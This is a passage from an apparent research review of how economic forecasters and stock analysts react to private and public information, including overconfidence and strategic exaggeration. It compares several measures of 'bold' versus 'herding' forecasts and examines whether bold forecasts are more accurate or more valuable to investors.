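Suppose the old forecast, a private signal and a public figure are equally precise, so each deserves a weight of one third. An overconfident analyst who thinks the private signal is twice as precise as it is gives it a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. If a researcher could separate the parts of the revision, the coefficient would be −0.33 for the private part and +0.33 for the public part. The ordinary regression would combine them and give −0.14, which hides the underreaction to public news and understates the overreaction to the private signal.

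Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, tested reactions to particular pieces of public information, such as the previous survey's consensus and the latest change in unemployment. They found that individual forecasters revised their inflation forecasts too much overall, but overreacted to some public information and underreacted to other kinds. (For the same price index, Bordalo and colleagues had found no clear individual overreaction, perhaps because they looked three quarters ahead instead of four.)

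Broer and Kohlhas explain the mixture by assuming that forecasters overrate their own information and also think it is better than other people's. Forecasters who think little of the others will tend to ignore the consensus, but they also expect the others to respond weakly to news, and so may read too much into any movement. Suppose the consensus rises by 5 cents. If the others really move halfway, the news was worth 10 cents, but a forecaster who thinks they move only a quarter of the way will conclude that it was worth 20. Which effect is stronger depends on the piece of information. This fits the results, but the theory could also fit almost any single finding, so direct evidence of overconfidence is important. Forecasters in the survey also state how likely they think different outcomes are, and Broer and Kohlhas found signs of overconfidence in those answers.

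Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, find a simpler pattern, in which forecasters gave too little weight to the previous survey's consensus and too much to everything else they knew. Their result may differ from Broer and Kohlhas's because they counted only the part of public news that surprised each forecaster. If official figures show growth of 3%, the surprise is zero for a forecaster who expected 3% and one percentage point for a forecaster who expected 2%.

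Gemmi and Valchev argue that forecasters know what the evidence implies but report something else to stand out. They ran the same test on the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff write for the bank's policy meetings and that the public sees only about five years later, and found neither overreaction nor underreaction. This fits their argument, because staff who do not compete for attention have no reason to exaggerate. But a large, well-resourced team writes the Greenbook, and discussion probably removes much of the private error that an individual would leave in. The comparison would be cleaner if the same people had written both kinds of forecast.

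Gemmi and Valchev argue that forecasters in the Philadelphia survey may have reason to stand out even though the survey is anonymous, because the same people also take part in surveys that name them and, for convenience, send the same numbers to both.

Exaggeration can make the consensus more accurate while making each forecaster less accurate. In the one-signal example, raising the weight on the signal from 0.5 to 0.6 increases an individual's expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.52 but reduces that of the consensus from 0.25 to 0.16, because averaging removes the extra private noise and keeps the extra information. In their 2023 working paper, Gemmi and Valchev estimated that strategic reporting makes the consensus 30% to 100% more precise than the average of forecasters' actual beliefs.

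Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, identified public news from the survey form, which shows the latest official figures next to the boxes where forecasters enter their predictions, so forecasters can't easily miss them. The researchers measured the news in each figure as the difference between it and the forecaster's prediction a quarter earlier. They then split every revision into a part explained by public news, a part explained by the forecaster's previous forecast, and a residual, and tested whether each part predicted forecast errors.

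Forecasters overreacted to the residual for almost all of the 14 variables and at almost every horizon. They stayed too close to their own previous forecasts for every variable and horizon. They underreacted to public news in most cases but overreacted to it for some variables. Adam and colleagues show that overconfidence can produce all of this. Forecasters trust an old forecast too much because it contains their earlier private signals, which they also overrated. As a result, they give too little weight to the official figures.

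They estimate that forecasters underestimate the typical size of the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. In the one-signal example, a factor of two would raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.8, and a factor of five to 0.96. Adam and colleagues do not try to explain why forecasters rely so much on private information, and they accept that a wish to stand out could also be the reason.

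### Stock analysts' revenue forecasts

Taipliadis (2024, last revised December 2025), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, looked for the same pattern in stock analysts' I/B/E/S forecasts of US companies' quarterly revenues, one to six quarters ahead. Taipliadis chose revenues because share splits and tax rules complicate earnings per share. With the ordinary regression, the consensus underreacted in forecasts up to a year ahead. The individual coefficients were mostly indistinguishable from zero, and negative only at one and six quarters.

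The individual result might be weak because different reactions cancel out. To separate them, Taipliadis first estimated a "rational consensus", which is the forecast that public information alone would justify. Whenever analysts publish forecasts for a company, this estimate moves part of the way towards that day's average, and it moves further when more analysts have reported. The revision then divides into three parts:

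- **Correction**: the old consensus minus the analyst's old forecast. This is how far the analyst would have to move just to get back to the consensus.
- **Public**: the analyst's usual response to a change in the consensus.
- **Private**: whatever is left.

Suppose an analyst forecasts revenues of $102 million when the consensus is $100 million. The consensus then rises to $102 million, and the analyst raises the forecast to $105 million. If this analyst usually responds to 90% of a change in the consensus, the $3 million revision is the sum of a correction of −$2 million, a public part of +$1.8 million and a private part of +$3.2 million. On average, the public part accounted for just over 43% of a revision, the private part for just under 30% and the correction for just over 26%.

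| | One quarter ahead | Three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Public part | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Private part | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Correction | +0.32 | +0.38 |

These coefficients come from regressing forecast errors on all three parts together. Analysts overreacted to private information and, at the longer horizon, slightly underreacted to public information. The positive coefficient on the correction means that analysts whose forecasts had been above the consensus were still forecasting too high after revising. With the one-quarter coefficients, the forecast in the example would be about $3 million too high on average, so the best prediction is roughly $102 million, the same as the consensus.

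Here too, analysts reacted differently to good and bad news. They underreacted to public news only when it was bad, and they overreacted to private news most strongly when it was good.

Taipliadis also calculated that when public news justified raising a revenue forecast by 1%, an average analyst raised it by 0.97%. When private news justified a 1% increase, the analyst raised it by 1.08%. For a forecast of $100 million, the increase would be $30,000 too small after the public news and $80,000 too large after the private news.

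These mistakes look very small next to the coefficient of −0.73, which implies that analysts should reverse almost three quarters of the private part of a revision. The two calculations define private news differently. For the basis-point figures, Taipliadis corrected each forecast using the estimated coefficients, then treated its remaining distance from the consensus as genuine private news. The 8 basis points are therefore only as reliable as that correction, and they probably understate how much of a typical analyst's disagreement with the consensus is mistaken.

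### Could anyone have used this at the time?

Taipliadis ran the same kind of check as Halperin and Mazlish, correcting analysts' forecasts from 2005 to mid-2023 with coefficients estimated only from revenues that companies had already reported.

Correcting forecasts with the ordinary regression's single coefficient made them slightly less accurate than the analysts' own at every horizon except six quarters. Correcting them with three coefficients reduced squared errors by 14.86% one quarter ahead, 7.12% three quarters ahead and 4.05% six quarters ahead. The one-quarter improvement amounts to a typical error about 8% smaller. On average, 57% of analysts would have benefited.

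The test uses some hindsight. The starting point for the rational consensus includes a measure of how reliable the first forecasts were, and Taipliadis calculates that measure from the revenues the company later reported. This probably matters little, because the results were similar with a plain average of the past seven days' forecasts, which doesn't need the measure.

The improvement also does not show that analysts misjudged their information, since scaling back a merely noisy forecast would help too.

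### What is in the private part?

None of these researchers observed private information. They inferred it from what was left after accounting for public news, so their estimates of private information also include anything their measure of public news missed.

Part of the apparent overreaction may be noise. If the private part of a revision consisted of information that the analyst used perfectly plus random error, and the random error made up 73% of its variance, the coefficient would be −0.73 even without overconfidence. When Adam and colleagues replaced each forecaster's residual with the average across forecasters, errors fell. They take this as evidence that the residual is private information, but averaging would also remove random error. Random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation for stock analysts, though, because a careless number this month should not make next month's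 forecast too high. Analysts who had been above the consensus stayed too high, which suggests that at least some of the private part is a lasting opinion.

Public news can also be counted as private information. Adam and colleagues counted only the official figures on the questionnaire as public, so if oil prices jump between two surveys, the resulting revisions count as private even though everyone knows about the jump. Two analysts can also read the same press release and disagree about whether a price increase will last. Their judgements are private although the news was public, and it is unclear whether to call a mistake in them overconfidence about private information or a misreading of public information.

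Timing also makes it hard to separate public from private news in stock analysts' forecasts. On most days when anyone forecasts a company's revenues, only one analyst does. If that analyst is the first to respond to a public announcement, the response can look private because the consensus has not caught up. If the analyst instead has a private insight, the estimated consensus moves towards it, so some of the insight looks public. Taipliadis repeated the analysis using only days when several analysts reported and still found that analysts treated public and private news differently.

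The private part may also include deliberate exaggeration. Taipliadis assumes that analysts who want to distort their forecasts do so in the first one, so the distortion would appear in the correction and not in their reactions to news. But an analyst who wants to be noticed could exaggerate every time, and the private part would then measure what the analyst chose to publish rather than believed.

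### How stock analysts differ from economic forecasters

Evidence from economic forecasters shows that a consensus can underreact while its members overreact, but stock analysts may not behave this way. In the short-term earnings forecasts that Banerjee and colleagues studied, individual analysts underreacted too.

Stock analysts also publish at different times. Economic forecasters answer the same questionnaire during the same few weeks, after seeing the previous round's average, whereas stock analysts can revise on any day, often after seeing what others have just published. Their consensus can therefore include outdated forecasts, which make it appear to react slowly to news.

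The revenue consensus also averages fewer forecasts, with just under four analysts for an average company and quarter, compared with about 40 forecasters in the Philadelphia survey. Averaging so few forecasts leaves much of the private noise in the consensus. In the one-signal example, when analysts use the efficient weight, the consensus coefficient is 0.6 with four analysts and 0.95 with 40. When they use a weight of 0.6, it is 0.33 with four analysts and 0.63 with 40. Consensus coefficients could therefore differ between companies with many and few analysts even if every analyst behaved identically.

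The private information is also different. Economic forecasters mostly work from the same official statistics, so their private information is largely their own model or judgement, while stock analysts may know facts that others don't. A forecast at a given distance from the consensus could therefore deserve more weight when it comes from a stock analyst. But stock analysts publish under their own names, and their clients may reward them for being noticed, so they have more reason to exaggerate than forecasters in an anonymous survey.

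## How is a bold forecast identified?

Researchers who study whether analysts exaggerate, or whether unusual forecasts deserve attention, have identified unusual forecasts in several ways. A forecast that is bold by one measure can be timid by another. Suppose an analyst previously forecast that a company would earn $1.00 a share, the consensus is $1.10, and the analyst is about to publish a new forecast.

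### Distance from the consensus

The simplest measure of boldness is the absolute difference between the forecast and the consensus. If the consensus is $1.10, a forecast of $1.02 is bolder than one of $1.11 because it is eight cents away instead of one. But eight cents is a small difference for a company that earns $12 a share and a large one for a company that earns 20 cents. Analysts' forecasts also vary more when a company's earnings are hard to predict, so the absolute difference partly reflects the company's predictability.

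Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, wanted to know whether analysts at different stages of their careers deviate from the consensus to different degrees. To compare analysts across companies, they ranked those who covered the same company by distance, with rank 1 for the closest, and converted the ranks to a score between 0 and 1:

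score = (rank − 1) / (number of analysts − 1)

Suppose the consensus is $1.10 and four other analysts' forecasts are 2, 3, 5 and 9 cents from it. A forecast of $1.02 is 8 cents away, farther than three of the four, so it scores 3/4 = 0.75. A forecast of $1.11 is closer than all four and scores 0.

The ranking doesn't depend on how large the gaps are. If the most distant forecast moved from 9 cents to 90 cents away from the consensus, every score would stay the same. The score is also crude when few analysts cover a company. With only two, one always scores 0 and the other 1, even if their forecasts are 1.0 and 1.1 cents away.

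### Above or below both numbers

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, sorted forecasts into two groups, bold and herding. A forecast is bold if it is above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. Any other revised forecast is herding. An analyst who only wanted to catch up with the others would not go past the consensus, so going past it suggests another reason for the revision.

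| New forecast | Distance from the consensus | Distance score | Clement and Tse's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.94 | 16 cents | 1 | Bold |
| $1.02 | 8 cents | 0.75 | Herding |
| $1.09 | 1 cent | 0 | Herding |
| $1.11 | 1 cent | 0 | Bold |
| $1.20 | 10 cents | 1 | Bold |

The forecast of $1.11 is bold although it is only one cent from the consensus of $1.10, and the analyst who raised it from $1.00 moved nine cents closer to the consensus. The forecast of $1.02 is herding although it is eight cents from the consensus. A move from $1.15 to $1.20 also counts as bold, but it takes the analyst farther from the consensus.

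Gleason and Lee (2003), in *Analyst Forecast Revisions and Market Price Discovery*, had already made a similar distinction to study how share prices respond to revisions. They called revisions that provide new information "high-innovation" and those that merely move towards the consensus "low-innovation". The revision to $1.02 is low-innovation, while the one to $1.11 is high-innovation because it goes past the consensus. Researchers still use the Clement and Tse version. *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts* (2024), for instance, applied it to analysts' reports from 2015 to 2023 and estimated that bold reports were worth 29% more than herding ones to an investor who could trade on them early.

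The labels describe a forecast's position, which is an imperfect guide to why the analyst chose that number. For example, an analyst whose evidence supports $1.20 may publish $1.11 for fear of standing out. That forecast counts as bold, even though the analyst is herding in the everyday sense.

A herding forecast can also contain more private information than a bold one. Suppose the efficient weight on the analyst's private signal is 0.25. An analyst whose signal is $1.14, four cents above the consensus, should then make a bold forecast of $1.11. An analyst whose signal is $0.78, 32 cents below the consensus, should forecast $1.02. The second signal is much further from the consensus, but the forecast is labeled "herding" because the analyst's old forecast was even lower. If the old forecast had been $1.05, the same new forecast would have been bold.

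### Who moves first

An analyst with better information might also stand out by publishing it before the others do. Cooper, Day and Lewis (2001), in *Following the leader*, ranked analysts by the timeliness of their forecasts, alongside their accuracy and the unusual trading that followed. Their measure of timeliness, the leader-follower ratio, uses only dates. The researcher takes a fixed number of other analysts' forecasts before and after each forecast by the analyst, and calculates

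ratio = total days from the earlier forecasts to the analyst's / total days from the analyst's to the later ones

Suppose the last five forecasts came 20, 15, 12, 9 and 4 days before the analyst's, a total of 60 days, and the next five came 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 days after it, a total of 20. The ratio of the first total to the second is 3, because the other analysts published slowly before this forecast and quickly after it. A follower has a ratio below one, because followers publish soon after a burst of other forecasts and others respond slowly. If the timing of the others' forecasts had nothing to do with this analyst, a ratio of 3 or more would still occur about once in twenty times, so one forecast is not enough to identify a leader.

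*Leaders and Followers among Security Analysts* (Wang, 2006), a master's project at McMaster University, applied the ratio to analysts of US technology companies from 1994 to 2003. Leaders' forecasts were slightly further from the consensus, with an average distance score of 0.52 against 0.48 for followers. The difference was statistically significant but so small that the ratio and the distance score must mostly identify different analysts. Few analysts remained leaders for long. In an average year, 31.73% of analysts led on at least one company, but only 4.60% did so three years running. If leadership were random each year, the figure would be about 3%.

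The ratio can also make an analyst look influential when others are only reacting to the same news. If a company recalls a product, every analyst will revise within days, and the first to do so will look like a leader. To reduce this problem, Wang removed forecasts issued within five days of an earnings report, but the data still include forecasts made in response to product recalls and mergers.

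*How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?* separates analysts' influence on one another from news that reaches them all. It examines sequences of three forecasts by two analysts. For example, one analyst forecasts $1.00, another then publishes $1.10, and the first revises. The paper estimates that the other forecast causes the first analyst to move by an average of 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent of the gap, or about 2 to 4 cents here. A move from $1.00 to $1.02 is about what the other analyst's influence alone would produce, which supports calling it herding. A move to $1.11 would need some further cause, though that could be public news.

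### Opinions that go against the news

An analyst can disagree with the crowd without publishing an unusual number, because the forecast is only one part of the report. *Analyst Contrarianism* defines a contrarian analyst as one whose overall opinion runs against the direction of the earnings surprise or the revision. For example, after a company beats the consensus by 5 cents, an analyst might raise the next forecast from $1.00 to $1.02 but warn clients that the gain came from a one-off tax refund and that the shares are too expensive. This analyst holds a contrarian opinion despite issuing a herding forecast. An analyst who raises the forecast to $1.11 and praises the results is bold but not contrarian.

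By this definition, analysts were contrarian in about 11% to 15% of reports. The measure requires judging the tone of a whole report, but it does not depend on the consensus being up to date when the analyst revises.

### Sorting revisions by the information they follow

Drake and colleagues instead asked which public information each revision seemed to follow. They collected 370,771 forecasts that 3,399 analysts issued just after earnings reports between 2010 and 2017. They started with 148 public signals that might have influenced the forecasts and kept 115 after dropping those that were often missing or nearly duplicated others. Then they ran 1,000 regressions of analysts' revisions on random sets of 20 to 40 signals and counted how often each signal mattered.

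From the results they chose 12 signals, three from each of four groups:

- **Fundamentals**: changes in sales, cash flow and capital spending.
- **Momentum**: the share price's reactions to recent earnings reports, the return on the shares since the analyst's last forecast, and the number of recent increases in earnings.
- **Valuation**: the company's book value, cash flow and sales, each relative to its share price.
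- **Herding**: the change in the consensus since the analyst's last forecast, the change in long-term growth forecasts, and the tone of press coverage.

The researchers kept cash flow relative to price for variety, although it mattered in only 59% of the regressions that included it.

A single regression on the 12 signals explained about 40% of the variation in revisions. Drake and colleagues suspected that analysts used the signals in several distinct ways, so they estimated several regressions at once, a method called clusterwise regression. Each forecast starts with a weight in every regression, and its weights add up to one. When a regression predicts a forecast's revision badly, the forecast's weight in that regression falls. The computer re-estimates the regressions with the new weights until the weights settle. Each forecast then belongs to the regression in which it has the largest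 weight.

The researchers tried between 2 and 20 regressions and settled on six. One captured a few extreme revisions, less than 1% of the total, which they discarded. They named the other five after the signals the revisions followed. The last two columns of the table compare how often analysts changed type for the same company between consecutive quarters with how often they would have done so if types were assigned at random.

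| Type | What the revisions follow | Share of forecasts | Changed type | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quant | Fundamentals and momentum | 10% | 83% | 90% |
| Sundry | No clear pattern | 15% | 80% | 85% |
| Contrarian | The opposite of the herding signals | 17% | 78% | 83% |
| Herder | Changes in the consensus | 27% | 69% | 73% |
| Independent | Hardly any of the 12 signals | 31% | 65% | 69% |

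Among analysts who covered three companies in a quarter, only 6.7% made the same type of forecast for all three. If the types had been assigned at random in the proportions shown in the table, about 5.9% would have done so. It therefore makes little sense to call someone a "bold analyst" or a "herder" based on a few forecasts.

The names can also mislead, because a Herder forecast follows changes in the consensus but need not be close to it. Suppose an analyst forecasts $1.10 when the consensus is $1.00. The consensus then rises to $1.05, and the analyst raises the forecast to $1.15 in response. This looks like a Herder forecast, but it is bold under Clement and Tse's rule because $1.15 is above both the analyst's old forecast and the consensus.

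Drake and colleagues say that the Independent forecasts may reflect private information, as the name suggests. But the 12 signals explained about 71% of the variation in the Independent revisions. Signals with such weak effects can explain that much only if the revisions differ little from one another, so many of these forecasts may be small changes. Several regressions also fit better than one partly because the method assigns each forecast to the regression that suits it best.

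The types depend on which signals Drake and colleagues include. They left out the latest earnings surprise because they expected nearly all analysts to rely on it. When they added it, along with the revenue surprise, they found seven usable types instead of five, and these were harder to tell apart. They acknowledge that other signals might have led to different conclusions.

### Old forecasts and late forecasts

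Most of these measures need a consensus, and an out-of-date consensus can make an ordinary forecast look bold. In the example, suppose the other analysts' forecasts, which average $1.10, all predate a strong sales report this morning that justifies raising each by 5 cents. An up-to-date consensus would be $1.15. A new forecast of $1.11 would then lie between the analyst's old forecast of $1.00 and the consensus, so it would be classified as herding instead of bold, and its distance from the consensus would be four cents instead of one.

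Researchers limit this problem by removing old forecasts or giving them less weight, as Chen and Jiang did. Wang removed forecasts more than 100 days old, but because companies report every three months, some of the remaining forecasts can still predate the latest earnings report. When a forecast is close to the consensus, calculating the consensus differently can shift it by a cent or two, which can be enough to reverse the two-way label.

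A forecast can also look timid because of when it was issued. As the earnings report approaches, analysts know more about the quarter and their forecasts converge, so a forecast issued in the last week is usually closer to the consensus than one issued three months earlier. A researcher who compares the two could wrongly conclude that the later analyst is afraid to disagree. Wang therefore compared forecasts as they stood six months before the end of the company's financial year, when there was still enough uncertainty for them to differ.

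### Skill and exaggeration in one number

Even with a fresh consensus and forecasts from the same day, distance has a more basic flaw, which Chen and Jiang express in a formula. An analyst who gives a private signal, y, a weight of k publishes ky + (1 − k)c, where c is the consensus. The distance from the consensus is therefore k(y − c). The signal and the consensus have independent errors, so the expected square of y − c is the sum of their variances. If p is the precision of the consensus and h is the efficient weight, that sum equals 1/(hp), and

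expected squared distance = k²/(hp) = (h/p) × (k/h)²

The term k/h measures exaggeration. It is 1 when the analyst gives the signal its efficient weight and 2 when the analyst gives it twice that weight. The term h/p reflects both the precision of the consensus and the analyst's skill, because better private information has a higher efficient weight. An analyst can be far from the consensus because of either term.

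The table gives typical distances (root mean square) when the consensus has a typical error of 5.8 cents.

| Analyst | Efficient weight (h) | Actual weight (k) | k/h | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and efficient | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 3.7 cents |
| Unskilled, exaggerates a lot | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 3.7 cents |
| Very skilled, holds back | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 3.3 cents |
| Unskilled, exaggerates a little | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.7 cents |

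The first two analysts are equally far from the consensus, although one weighs the evidence correctly and the other doubles the weight on a poor signal. Of the last two, the one who holds back is further from the consensus than the one who exaggerates, so using distance to measure exaggeration would rank them in the wrong order. Chen and Jiang found the same pattern in their data, where abler analysts were further from the consensus but overweighted their private information less.

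The formula also explains why late forecasts tend to be closer to the consensus. Suppose that by the last weeks of the quarter the typical error of the consensus has halved, from 5.8 to 2.9 cents, and the typical error of the analyst's own signal has halved too. The efficient weight is unchanged, but p is four times as large, so the typical distance from the consensus also halves. For an analyst whose efficient weight is 0.25 and who uses that weight, the distance falls from 2.9 to 1.4 cents.

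Ranking analysts by distance removes p from the comparison if they all forecast at the same time, but the ranks still combine h with k/h. Clement and Tse's label also combines them. The analyst with a signal of $0.78 should publish $1.02, which counts as herding. If the same analyst doubles the weight on the signal without learning anything new, the forecast becomes $0.94, which counts as bold because it is below both the old forecast and the consensus.

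## Are bold forecasts more accurate, and do investors learn more from them?

Researchers have judged forecasts by how close they come to actual earnings, how much they improve on the analyst's own previous forecast, and how much they move the share price. A forecast can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

| Analyst | Old forecast | New forecast | Label | Distance from actual earnings | Improvement on old forecast | Share price response |
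|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | $1.09 | Herding | 3 cents | 9 cents | None |
| B | $1.08 | $1.16 | Bold | 4 cents | None | +0.5% |
| C | $0.90 | $1.20 | Bold | 8 cents | 14 cents | +2% |

Analyst C improved the most and moved the price the most, but was still the furthest from actual earnings. Analyst A was the most accurate, but investors learned nothing new because A's forecast was one cent below the consensus, which they already knew.

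### Accuracy

Clement and Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate in the past, had more experience or worked for a large brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries.

Clement and Tse also found that forecast errors were more strongly related to revisions for herding forecasts than for bold ones, which suggests that the herding revisions were too small. They concluded that bold forecasts include more of the analyst's private information.

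An out-of-date consensus could produce the same pattern, because an analyst who revises only as far as the consensus does not fully account for the latest news. Noise or exaggeration in bold forecasts would also lower the coefficient from regressing their errors on their revisions, and could hide underreaction.

If all analysts were equally well informed and weighted the evidence correctly, bold forecasts would be no more accurate than herding ones. For example, if the consensus is $1.10 and an analyst correctly gives her own signal a weight of 0.25, she makes a bold forecast of $1.11 after a signal of $1.14 and a herding forecast of $1.02 after a signal of $0.78. The typical error is 5 cents in both cases.

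Differences in skill alone would create only a small gap in accuracy. Suppose half of analysts are like this one and the other half have signals as precise as the consensus, so their efficient weight is 0.5 and their typical error is 4.1 cents. If everyone's old forecast is 2 cents below the consensus, the less skilled analysts will make bold forecasts 74% of the time and the more skilled 81%. The typical error of the bold forecasts is then about 2% smaller than that of the others. Analysts who hold back could account for more of the gap. One who ignores a useful signal and copies the consensus has a typical error of 5.8 cents instead of 5.

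### Share prices

Investors can learn from a forecast only if the share price doesn't already reflect its information. Gleason and Lee found that investors did not distinguish enough between revisions that contained new information and those that only moved towards the consensus. After a revision, share prices kept drifting in the same direction, and much of this drift came when the company reported earnings or analysts revised again. The immediate reaction therefore understated how much investors could have learned from the more informative revisions.

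Gleason and Lee (2003) found that prices adjusted faster and more completely after revisions by *Institutional Investor*'s all-stars than after those by less famous analysts with excellent records of accuracy. Prices also adjusted faster for companies that many analysts covered. They may respond to revisions faster now, as they do to earnings reports.

In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim (2007) studied analysts' buy, hold and sell recommendations from November 1993 to December 2005. Share prices reacted more strongly to revisions that moved a recommendation away from the consensus than to those that moved it closer. They explain this with a model in which analysts dislike standing out and investors know it.

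In the model, an analyst who changes a recommendation gains β if the share price then moves in the predicted direction and loses γ if it doesn't. The analyst also pays a penalty of δ times the squared gap between the recommendation and the consensus. Changing the recommendation is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is greater than

[γ + δ × (new gap² − old gap²)] / (β + γ)

Suppose β is 1, γ is 2 and δ is 0.2. Recommendations run from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), and the consensus is 4 (buy). An analyst who upgrades from hold to buy moves to the consensus and needs to be only 60% sure, while one who upgrades from buy to strong buy moves a point above it and needs to be 73% sure. Investors should therefore raise the price more after the second upgrade. If analysts liked to stand out, δ would be negative and investors should raise the price more after the first.

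The stronger reaction is good evidence that investors learn more from recommendations that move away from the consensus, but weaker evidence that analysts herd. An analyst may upgrade a stock from hold to buy after other analysts have already responded to the same good news. The share price will have risen by then, so the upgrade will barely move it even if the analyst wasn't trying to conform.

Jegadeesh and Kim concluded that analysts at larger brokerages were more likely to herd, while Clement and Tse found that they were more likely to be bold. Their findings may differ because the first study inferred herding from price reactions to recommendations and the second from the position of earnings forecasts.

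The first reaction to a bold recommendation can also be wrong. *Bold Stock Recommendations* found that prices initially reacted more strongly to bold recommendations than to others. Over the next 30 days, shares earned further returns if other analysts confirmed the bold view, but the initial movement significantly reversed if they did not. Confirmed recommendations were more common, so investors were right on average to react. Neither the analyst's experience nor the size of the brokerage predicted which recommendations would be confirmed. The confirming recommendations may have caused some of the further returns, since they also move prices.

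### What is a bold report worth?

The estimate that bold reports are worth 29% more than herding ones comes from Lv's *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*. Lv measured how much an investor could earn by having a report two days before it became public. For reports on S&P 100 companies from 2015 to 2023, Lv trained a model to predict the share's return over the three days around publication, relative to the market, from the report's text and the analyst's revisions. The value of the report is

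[r² − (r − p)²] / price impact

where r is the actual return and p the predicted one. The top of the fraction measures how much the prediction reduced the squared surprise in the return. The price impact is how far the investor's own trades push the price, which limits how much the investor can profitably buy or sell.

Suppose the model predicts a return of 2% and the actual return is 3%. The squared surprise is 0.03² = 0.0009 without the report and 0.01² = 0.0001 with it, a reduction of 0.0008. Lv's average price impact was 0.34 per billion dollars, so buying $1 million of shares raises the price by about 0.034%. Dividing 0.0008 by 0.34 per billion dollars values the report at about $2.4 million. The average value in Lv's data was $0.47 million.

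Lv then regressed the logarithm of the value on whether the report was bold, allowing for average differences between companies, analysts and years. The coefficient was 0.290, which Lv interprets as bold reports being 29% more valuable, although the exact conversion, e^0.290 − 1, gives about 34%. Bold reports explained more of the movement in share prices, but the price impact was about the same for bold and other reports.

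The formula does not include earnings, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Analyst C's forecast of $1.20 missed by 8 cents, but anyone who bought the shares before the forecast became public would have profited from the 2% rise.

The regression also leaves out the reports that would have misled investors. It uses the logarithm of each report's value, so Lv dropped reports with negative values, which occur whenever the share moves in the opposite direction from the prediction or less than half as far. In a similar regression by company, only 8,030 of 17,672 observations remained. The 29% difference between bold and herding reports therefore applies only to reports that turned out to be useful. If bold reports mislead investors more often than herding reports do, their overall advantage is smaller.

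Timing may also explain part of the difference. Reports from the first week after an earnings announcement were worth $0.84 million on average, much more than later ones, and the boldness regression doesn't account for timing. Lv excluded reports issued on the day of the announcement, but the three-day return around a report published one day later still includes the market's reaction to the earnings.

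The reports that are not bold may also include some that repeated an old forecast. Reports that revised an earnings forecast explained about 16% of the variation in returns, while those that repeated one explained essentially none. Part of the 29% could therefore reflect the value of revising a forecast at all, whether or not the revision is bold.

### Extreme forecasts and unpredictable companies

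Michel and Pandes (2013) found in *Analyst Forecast Revisions and Overconfidence* that forecasts far from the consensus were much less accurate. They used analysts' forecasts of US companies' annual earnings from 1985 to 2012, and measured each forecast's distance from the previous month's consensus as a percentage of the share price. They called the furthest fifth each month "extreme revisions" and the closest fifth "modest revisions", although the measure doesn't use the analyst's own previous forecast.

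The extreme forecasts were almost five times less accurate than the modest ones. Michel and Pandes concluded that the analysts who made them were overconfident. Nearly half of the analysts who made extreme forecasts in one year did so again the next.

But some companies' earnings are harder to predict, so their analysts disagree more and make larger errors. Suppose the consensus is typically off by 5.8 cents for a biotech company and 1.2 cents for an electricity company. Both companies' shares trade at $50, and their analysts all give their private signals the efficient weight of 0.25.

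| | Biotech company | Electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the consensus | 5.8 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Typical distance of a forecast from the consensus | 2.9 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Typical error of a forecast | 5.0 cents | 1.0 cents |

The biotech forecasts are five times as far from the consensus and their errors are five times as large, although none of the analysts is overconfident. Analysts usually cover the same companies from year to year, so those who follow unpredictable companies would also keep making extreme forecasts.

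Michel and Pandes separately examined companies with more and less uncertain earnings, using three measures of uncertainty. Where earnings were more uncertain, the gap between extreme and modest forecasts was 31% to 92% wider and accuracy was 63% to 126% worse. They expected this because people tend to be more overconfident when a task is difficult, but the example above would produce the same pattern. Comparing analysts who forecast the same company in the same month would better distinguish the two explanations.

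They also found that, among skilled analysts, those with more experience seemed more overconfident, especially about companies with uncertain earnings. This result depends on the same measure, so it could also arise if experienced analysts cover companies that are harder to forecast.

Michel and Pandes then tested whether investors shared the supposed overconfidence. Among companies with uncertain earnings, buying shares with extreme forecasts and shorting those with modest ones lost 0.58% to 0.76% a month, after adjusting for common influences on returns. They inferred that investors had overvalued the shares with extreme forecasts.

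This seems to conflict with Gleason and Lee's finding that prices drift in the direction of a revision, but Michel and Pandes ignored direction. Suppose shares rise another 1% after extremely high forecasts and fall another 2% after extremely low ones. An investor who buys after the high forecasts and shorts after the low ones profits from both, but one who buys in both cases loses 0.5% on average if the two are equally common. Ignoring direction also makes it unclear whether the losses show overconfidence, because if analysts and investors had been too pessimistic about some companies, those shares should have done well later.

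### After a bold forecast fails

In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, Beshears and Milkman (2011) studied how analysts react when a forecast far from the consensus turns out to be wrong. They used 130,499 cases from January 1990 to March 2008 in which an analyst forecast a company's annual earnings both before and after a quarterly report. They focused on analysts whose quarterly forecasts were on the wrong side of the consensus, such as one who forecast $1.10 when the consensus was $1.00 and the company reported $0.90.

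Analysts at the consensus changed their annual forecast by 5.7 cents in the direction of the surprise for every 10 cents by which reported earnings differed from their own forecast. Analysts who had been one standard deviation from the consensus, on the wrong side, changed theirs by only 3.8 cents, a third less. This was true after both good and bad surprises, and more experienced analysts were no better.

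These analysts might have had good reason to keep their views, such as private information about the rest of the year. To test this, Beshears and Milkman calculated what the annual forecasts would have been if these analysts had responded like those at the consensus. The recalculated forecasts were more accurate on average, and a slightly stronger response would have been the most accurate.

But the loss of accuracy was probably small. The average surprise was equivalent to about 10 cents on a $50 share, so an analyst one standard deviation out would have moved about 2 cents too little. The average error of the updated annual forecasts was about 32 cents. The study also doesn't show that bold forecasts are generally less accurate, because it singles out analysts who have just been wrong.

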